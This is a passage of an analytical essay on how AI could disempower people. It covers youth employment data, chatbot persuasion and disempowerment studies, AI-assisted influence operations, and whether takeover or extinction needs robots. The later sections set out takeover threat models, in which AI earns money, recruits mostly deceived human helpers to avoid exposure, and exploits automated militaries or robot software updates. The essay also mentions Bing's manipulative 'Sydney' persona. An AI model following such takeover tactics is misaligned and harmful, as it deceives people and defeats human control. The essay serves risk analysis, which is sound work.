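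Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say a rise in the corporate share toward the oil figures would be a sign of the curse. The sign would be ambiguous, because the share measures how little a government depends on its people, and a government that depends little on them may still treat them well. Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world.

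### Why assistance would not be enough

All of these arguments depend on AI replacing human work across nearly the whole economy, rather than just making people better at it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of Drago and Laine's series, describes the result as people becoming less important and other means of production, such as factories and data centers, becoming more important. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. People will keep some bargaining power if there is always such work.

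A simple measure of bargaining power is the share of economic output that a general strike would stop. Let *a* be the share of firms that use AI, and *s* the share of those firms' output that AI could produce with no staff. If all firms are the same size, a strike would stop 1 − *a* × *s* of total output.

| | Firms using AI (*a*) | Their output AI could produce alone (*s*) | Output a strike would stop |
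|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 5% | 98.5% |
| AI use doubles, still as an assistant | 60% | 5% | 97% |
| AI use stays flat, but AI can replace most staff | 60% | 80% | 52% |

AI use doubles between the first two rows, but workers lose almost no influence. Between the last two rows, a strike loses nearly half its force, even though a survey of AI use would show no change.

The formula probably understates workers' power at first, because firms depend on each other. If automated firms need deliveries from firms that are on strike, the automated firms stop too. A few people in jobs that AI can't do could then have more leverage than ever, until AI can do those jobs too.

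People can keep their jobs and still lose influence, because *s* measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone has been dismissed. An employer who could soon replace the staff can already refuse them a pay rise. A law might reserve every judgeship for a human, but if AI writes the rulings and judges only sign them, the state has little to fear from judges who resign. The threat of replacement works only if employers could carry it out, so labor substitution is still the required channel. Firm workflows amplify the danger, since an office that relies on AI's advice is easier to automate later, and its staff may already have stopped making the decisions themselves.

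### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on replacement comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divides the ranking into five groups.

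Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

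The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. This is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that firms will stop investing in beginners, but also with an ordinary hiring slump.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated substitution from assistance, using Anthropic's data on whether people in each line of work ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Youth employment fell where people mainly handed tasks over. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over, and the effect shrank with age. Where people mainly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better. Counting AI users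 alone would not have shown this difference.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation went to college, and the smaller gap could plausibly be due to chance. They note that education might be a rival explanation, or might be how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge people learn from books. National surveys show a similar but weaker pattern.

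Even if AI caused all of the job loss, it would be small compared with the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe. People aged 22 to 25 held less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of their jobs were in the exposed groups, so the missing jobs come to about 1% of the total. Falling pay would be a more direct sign of lost bargaining power than slower hiring, but base pay hasn't adjusted.

### France and Canada

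French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively don't employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms.

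Journal du Net links the decline to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. But in the American data, the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work, so working from home doesn't seem to explain it.

By contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for Canada's fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that, up to December 2025, employment grew both in the jobs that AI seemed most likely to replace and in other jobs.

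I put more weight on the American result than on the Canadian one in judging whether substitution has begun, because the American one separates the two uses of AI and the gap has kept widening. Nobody yet has a good estimate of the size of the effect on a whole economy. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that studies can't yet show whether AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

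These studies all count jobs or hires, and none measures whether strikes have become less effective, whether governments rely less on workers' taxes, or who makes decisions inside firms. A young person who can't find office work has lost income and perhaps a career, but still has a vote that the state has reasons to respect.

### The jump on the Remote Labor Index

AI is becoming able to replace workers much faster than employers are using it to replace them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Over a similar length of time, from July 2025 to June 2026, the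 American youth employment gap grew by only four percentage points.

The index comes closer to *s* than any job figure does, because it measures whether AI can deliver a whole piece of work. But it covers only work that someone can do remotely and hand over as a finished project. A nurse's shift doesn't produce one, and neither does much of a manager's work. A client also needs a skilled person to spend time checking which 41% of the results are good.

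The index is a less direct measure of lost influence than the employment studies, because a high score doesn't mean that anyone has been replaced. But it matters for how much warning people would have. If employers are slow to use what AI can already do, they could later replace workers quickly, without waiting for better models. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

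### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen people's loss of influence and none that counteract it, as if people would not organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. The people AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were.

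He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union has strong worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Fear of advanced AI could also redirect its development before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that the path is unlikely to be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, regulation and democratic reform, but they say little about mass protest beyond suggesting that AI surveillance could contain it. Jedlička's examples are less reassuring about the outcome. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some futures may still end in disempowerment. People whose income depends on AI might also defend it against those it has displaced.

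His argument is stronger for early resistance than for late. The writers could bargain because studios still needed scripts from them. Once AI can do most of the work, a strike costs employers little, and people are left with the threat of revolt, which helped Omanis. Drago and Laine doubt that threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use cheap drones against an uprising. Even a government that gave in could withdraw its concessions later.

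### Ownership, redistribution and law

People might not need jobs if they owned the machines. A citizen with shares in AI companies would receive income and could vote on how the companies are run. But the shares would have to grow as fast as the economy. Suppose the public owns half of all capital through a fund that grows 5% a year, while the other half grows 20% a year. After 20 years the fund is worth 2.7 times as much, but the public's share has fallen from 50% to about 6%. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A fund that kept buying into the fastest-growing companies could avoid this. It would still rely on the state's courts and police to uphold its property rights, and the state might no longer need its citizens.

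Redistribution would be cheap if AI made the economy much larger. In an economy that used to produce 100 units and now produces 1,000, a 6% tax would replace the 60 units that workers once earned. Drago and Laine worry that a country that pays its people this way could fall behind one that doesn't, but at 6% the disadvantage would be modest. It is more doubtful that governments would keep paying. Norway's oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, but Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that this order matters, since most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

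Retired people are a partial counterexample to this argument. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Political rights can evidently outlast economic usefulness for part of the population. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows whether those rights would last if nobody's work were needed.

Laws could also keep people in charge directly by requiring human approval of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing AI to subsidize human work. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. A company can easily tolerate a rule that costs it 2% of its profits, but if AI improves until the same rule costs half of them, the company has a strong reason to evade it or lobby against it. A country that enforces the rule may also lose business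 to one that doesn't. Governments could limit that pressure by agreeing on common rules, which would be easier while they still depend on the people the rules protect.

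## Can chatbots used by a billion people cause a catastrophe?

People might also lose influence outside work, through the ideas, advice and company that AI gives them. Chatbots have more than a billion users, but most accounts of catastrophe don't depend on mass use. An AI takeover could begin in a company with no customers, and an attacker needs only one capable AI adviser, however many other people use it. Mass use matters most in two slower accounts. In one, AI becomes the main producer of culture. In the other, manipulation and distrust weaken institutions until a shock breaks them. Consumer chatbots amplify both threats, but neither requires them. The harms researchers have measured so far fall far short of a catastrophe.

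### How people could lose their influence over culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They compare its history to evolution, because ideas and customs compete and the ones people copy most survive. Some, such as recipes and currency, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses or by coercion. Until now the harm from a bad idea has been limited, because a community it badly damaged tended to lose out to others, and the idea disappeared too.

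AI could weaken this limit by taking over the work of creating, choosing and passing on ideas. If AI systems wrote most news and stories, recommended them to people and discussed them with one another, an ideology could survive even while ruining its believers. Ideas that AI can easily reproduce would also gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because machines could reproduce it. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material became training data for later models. Even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

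People would often have good reasons to go along with such a change. Chatbots offer patience and affection that many people can't get from anyone else, and AI-made entertainment is cheap and can suit each person's taste. As more of culture passed through AI, people who avoided it would miss more of what others talk about. AI might also learn to exploit human psychology faster than people learned to resist. Society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalization and addictive feeds.

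In the milder outcome, human culture would flourish but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to make elaborate art and share it widely, yet have little influence within the states around them. In the worst outcome, AI-driven culture would change too fast for people to understand, and some of it would harm them. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful ideologies spread less well between AI agents than benign ones did, which is mild evidence against the worst outcome.

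Consumer chat amplifies cultural disempowerment as a whole, but it is required only for the part in which AI replaces friends, therapists and advisers. If every chatbot and AI companion closed, media companies could still publish AI-written news, songs and videos, and recommendation systems could still choose what people saw. Those uses belong to firm workflows or labor substitution.

People's reactions to AI are hard to predict. Jedlička lists attachment and reactance (a tendency to resist pressure) among the mechanisms that could change the course of AI adoption. The two could work in opposite directions. Someone who loves an AI companion may oppose any restriction on it, while someone who feels that AI is pushing into every part of life may reject it altogether.

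### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" AI catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system.

Her scenario takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Mass surveillance has taught people to censor themselves, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order together. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

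Chat could contribute to a catastrophe, but whether it makes the difference depends on how bad other conditions are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can absorb a shock of 100 units, and that manipulation, unemployment and surveillance each reduce that limit by 15, leaving 55. A shock of 60 would then cause a collapse, and removing any one of the three harms would prevent it. If a fourth harm reduced the limit by another 15, to 40, removing manipulation alone would no longer prevent the collapse.

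Consumer chat therefore amplifies this threat. Manipulation in the scenario also comes from recommendation systems and fake videos. The cyberattack that completes the catastrophe does not require any chatbot users.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that it becomes permanent, since most of the disrupted systems recovered. Jedlička criticizes both her scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' account for leaving out resistance.

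### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

The best evidence on how chatbots affect their users' judgment comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and two of Kulveit's coauthors. The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values.

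For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot could wrongly describe the forest as scrubland, pressure the person into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what the person thinks. These harms are much narrower than losing influence over society, because someone a chatbot has misled still has a job and a vote.

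Conversations rarely show what users did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They had Claude rate that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case might involve a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user letting the chatbot make decisions in many parts of their life. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

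| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

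The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The true rate of harm could be higher, because many users never return to report a regret or don't realize that a belief is false. The severity ratings are also imprecise. Claude's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a case rated moderate by one and severe by the other counts as agreement.

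Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. In a separate test on artificial conversations, however, using a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers did not make disempowering answers substantially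 more or less common.

### Common harm is not the same as catastrophe

Even a rare harm affects many people when a chatbot is popular. Suppose people have one billion conversations with chatbots each day, and one in 10,000 leads to a seriously harmful decision. That would be 100,000 harmful decisions a day, or 36.5 million a year. Some people would lose their savings, and others would leave a good marriage or refuse medical treatment.

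Bad chatbot advice that harmed many people would be a major public health problem, but courts, power stations and elections could keep working. The people harmed would be scattered and make different mistakes, and most would have someone nearby who could help. Road accidents also injure huge numbers of people every year without threatening civilization. To cause a catastrophe, bad advice would have to push many people in the same direction or reach the few people whose decisions affect everyone else.

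### How well can chatbots change political opinions?

Political persuasion is one way to push many people in the same direction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested it on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, across 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again.

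Across the conditions tested, the models changed opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a written message did. After a month, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

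Tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than one point more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, the share of GPT-4o's claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling another model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

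A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared several models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, AI also increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

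When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to transform anyone's politics.

Repeated conversations could matter more. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each changes their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives each month. Over time, the total change would settle into a pattern of about 16.7 points just after each conversation, falling to 6.7 just before the next. This assumes every conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. People may tire of the argument or have already heard the best evidence.

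The experiments also guaranteed an attentive audience. In the 2026 study, paid participants typically spent 14 minutes discussing politics, which many people would avoid in ordinary life. Rival campaigns could use AI too. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so persuasive AI is unlikely to remain limited to a few rich organizations.

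### What influence campaigns have achieved

Real campaigns are a useful check on the laboratory results. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the center's published research themselves. Some of the operation's activity also seemed designed to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

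The Iranian operators invented journalists and used these identities to plant propaganda in news outlets in several parts of the world. They also posted large numbers of comments online.

The October operations were more successful than earlier ones. In 2024, OpenAI reported that the campaigns it had found didn't seem to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another fake think tank that reached relatively small audiences. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the October operations scored 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

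Even a high score doesn't mean a campaign changed people's minds. DiResta argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain. These cases also leave out undiscovered operations, which may include the most successful ones.

The campaigns depended very little on mass use of chatbots. Their audiences read articles and posts, while the operators used ChatGPT much as an office would. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operators used it to update their bosses. Restricting ChatGPT to organizations would have made little difference to an operator with a convincing fake company.

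### Few models and important users

Mass use would matter more if someone could influence what chatbots tell people. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. Researchers believe it is meant to make chatbots favor certain candidates by feeding them slanted material. This may not work, but if it does, it could affect voters who never visited the sites.

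The effect would depend on whether different chatbots made the same mistake. Suppose a million voters ask chatbots about a close election between two candidates, and the answers change 2% of their votes, or 20,000. If each error is equally likely to help either candidate, the changes mostly cancel out, and one candidate typically gains only about 100 votes. If every chatbot favors the same candidate, that candidate gains all 20,000.

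The company that supplies a popular model could exploit this without any fake websites. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could decide which positions it argues for. Participants in their experiments were also poor at telling when a persuader's claims were false. Still, a stolen election would become a catastrophe only if the winner could hold power unopposed, which would require controlling soldiers and officials, or the AI that had replaced them.

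Chatbots could also do great harm by misleading a few powerful people. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Officials might also ask chatbots about a military crisis, where a wrong answer could do much more damage than a bad speech. If ten ministers separately asked the same model whether a neighboring country was preparing an attack, and it gave them all the same wrong answer, they might mistake their agreement for confirmation and decide to go to war.

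This danger depends on a billion people using the model only to the extent that popularity makes officials trust it. Once a ministry builds the model into its procedures, the danger also depends on firm workflows, so closing consumer chat would not remove it. A separate intelligence assessment might remove it, if the analysts who wrote the assessment had not consulted the same model.

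## Which threats need AI to run robots, laboratories and factories?

A hostile AI system would depend on people to make its chips, repair its buildings and operate the power stations that supply its electricity. One objection is therefore that software alone cannot overpower the people who keep it running. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that murdering all humans would be suicide for the AI. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. If the chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would fail within three years, even if the electricity stayed on.

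This is a strong objection to human extinction scenarios but a much weaker one to other catastrophes, because most of those don't require AI to operate without people.

### Harm, control and survival

An AI system can do great harm without a robot, as long as it has some way to affect things that people depend on. For example, it could break into a power grid's computers or talk an employee into disabling a safety system.

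To take over, an AI would also have to stop people from fighting back. Governments could switch off its servers, cut its network connections or send in the police, so it would need enough force or enough allies to prevent this. It would not need to replace power station staff, who could go on working under new rulers as people have under many dictators.

To outlast humanity, AI would have to do all the work that keeps it running. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The robots would have to be in place already. An AI system might be able to maintain a power station with robots, but if companies had left that job to people, there might be no robots at the station when the people died. In January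 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks AI would need one to kill everyone and survive, but could plausibly take over while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

A team at the research organization RAND looked for ways AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that each would be immensely hard, though not impossible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore have to keep acting after society had collapsed. Even if it had no interest in its own survival, it would need machines that kept working for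 some time without people.

Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI system already in control could take as many years as it liked and order some people to build weapons for it, perhaps under a false pretext. If that is right, the lack of robots would delay extinction but would not prevent people from losing control to AI.

### Hiring, deceiving and threatening people

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how a takeover could begin without robots. It assumes that AI reaches human level around 2036, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Like Carlsmith, it predicts that such systems would earn money and recruit people. The recruits would rent servers and buy property for the AI systems,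 and the authorities might not notice because the property would officially belong to humans.

Many of these helpers would not need to know who they were working for. A builder who receives plans and payment by email may never ask whether the client is a person. Helpers who did know would be more likely to expose the plan. If each has a 1% chance of going to the police in a given year, 50 helpers have about a 61% chance of keeping the secret for that year, while 1,000 have almost no chance. An AI planning a secret takeover would therefore have to rely mostly on people it had fooled, at least until no authority was left to report it to.

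Robots become more important when AI systems need physical force. Cold Takes suggests that AI systems could build factories and military equipment on their own property, or hack other people's equipment to disable it. Governments might also supply the force. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage at which every country relies on an entirely automated military, and argues that it would then be trivially easy for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

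How securely AI could rule through people depends on how many it would need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagine an AI system that makes all the important decisions and directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks even a society run by AI would need far more than a thousand, because the jobs are scattered and have to be done on site, such as freeing a jammed machine in a Chilean mine.

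A ruler that depended on tens of millions of workers would have to keep most of them alive, fed and willing to work, while one that needed only a thousand could bribe or threaten them individually.

### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could remove this dependence through an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines at an accelerating pace. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Later, robots and automated factories reproduce themselves. The last phase is atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things atom by atom.

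In the first phase, an ordinary worker taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece could do some of a specialist's job, so existing factories could produce more, including more robots. The larger change comes when robots can do every job needed to make a robot. Today a second factory is of little use without people to staff it, but a robot economy could build its own workers, so it could put nearly everything it produced into further growth.

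In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He assumes that AI can already do all the thinking that human work involves, and uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy could double its output in about a year if it reinvested everything. Construction delays would make doubling take longer, but still well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

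A million robots that doubled in number every year would become about a billion in ten years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If they doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, it would take only about four and a half years. Most of the growth comes late. With yearly doublings, there would be 32 million robots after five years, about 3% of the final number.

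The start would be slower than these figures suggest, because there aren't yet enough factories that make robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

An economy could grow this quickly and still depend on people. Binder calculates that if humans had to keep doing one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. But production would stop if those people died or walked out, so self-sufficiency requires automating the last few tasks too. Lee expects people to keep doing these tasks, because it is often cheaper to automate 95% to 99% of a job with a specialized machine and hire a person for the rest.

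### What could slow it down

Raw materials are probably not the main obstacle. Mining accounts for about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so if mining became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by only about 9%. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

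Lee and Binder disagree more about robots' bodies. Lee points out that a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Binder replies that amputees have farmed and welded with hooks that have no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, the machine needed only a good enough controller, which AI could provide.

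That argument is convincing about dexterity, but it doesn't answer Lee's other worry, durability. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. If a motor in its elbow wore out every week, as in one of Lee's examples, and each repair cost more than $5,000, it would be cheaper to keep the people. Lee also recalls delivery robots that worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, their company was much larger, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

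Chip plants may be the hardest part to automate because much of the knowledge they need isn't in any manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these tasks long before then, because chip production is already a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. An AI system could also learn by trial and error, but it would run out of working chips if, for example, they lasted six years and relearning how to make them took ten. It might avoid this by making simpler, less efficient chips in very large numbers.

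Governments could also refuse permission to build. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, AI-driven autonomy makes testing robots and confirming their safety more complex. Binder doubts that rules could do more than delay the build-out, since it would move to whichever state or country allowed it. Chip production could not move as easily, because each step in the supply chain has only a few key players, according to AI Impacts. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the chips even if dozens of countries welcomed the factories.

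### How many robots does AI run today?

The world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics report *World Robotics 2026*. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 11% more than in 2024.

Most of these machines are a poor guide to what AI could do in the physical world. The IFR counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm or similar machine that moves along at least three axes, whether or not it uses AI. A typical welding arm repeats movements that an engineer programmed, and someone or something has to bring it the parts. An AI system that hijacked the arm could wreck a production line, but it could not send the arm to repair a transformer. The trend is also misleading, because a stock growing at 9% a year takes eight years to double. AI's means of acting in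 the physical world would look almost static even while newer kinds of robot multiplied.

Humanoid robots are closer to what an AI system would need, since they can move around places built for people. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), citing the same firm's research, reports that the total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

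Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the research firm IDC put the total for the first half of the year at nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. Even the highest figure is far smaller than the number of industrial robots.

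Few humanoid robots do productive physical work. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, more than 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together account for about 4,000 humanoids, or fewer than one for every 1,000 industrial robots in use.

These counts don't show how many robots run on general AI models, but there are some examples. The Chinese company Galbot has developed models for industrial work that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and it has tested a robot on a battery maker's production lines. HumanoidMegaHub, a trade site, reports that a 62-billion-parameter model built by Amazon already runs on 500 robots. These cases suggest that general models control a very small share of the world's robots, but the share could be several times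 larger than anyone has documented.

The number of physically capable robots matters even if they run simple software today, because new software could make an existing robot, such as one that dances at a theme park, more dangerous overnight. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update might put millions of robots in the service of a hostile AI system or government. These robots include drones and self-driving vehicles, which a count of humanoids leaves out.

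### Which threats wait for robots?

| Threat | Role of physical production | Who or what could do the physical work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of a misaligned AI system | Incidental | The data center's staff |
| Cyberattack on power or water systems | Incidental | The victim's own equipment |
| Biological attack | Amplifying | A trained person |
| AI takeover | Amplifying | People whom AI pays, deceives or threatens |
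| Coup using an openly loyal robot army | Required | Nobody, since human soldiers could refuse |
| Critch's web of companies without workers | Required | Nobody |
| Extinction that AI survives | Required | Nobody |

Gradual disempowerment depends partly on robots. AI could replace most office workers without them, but drivers, electricians and nurses would keep their bargaining power until machines could also do manual work.

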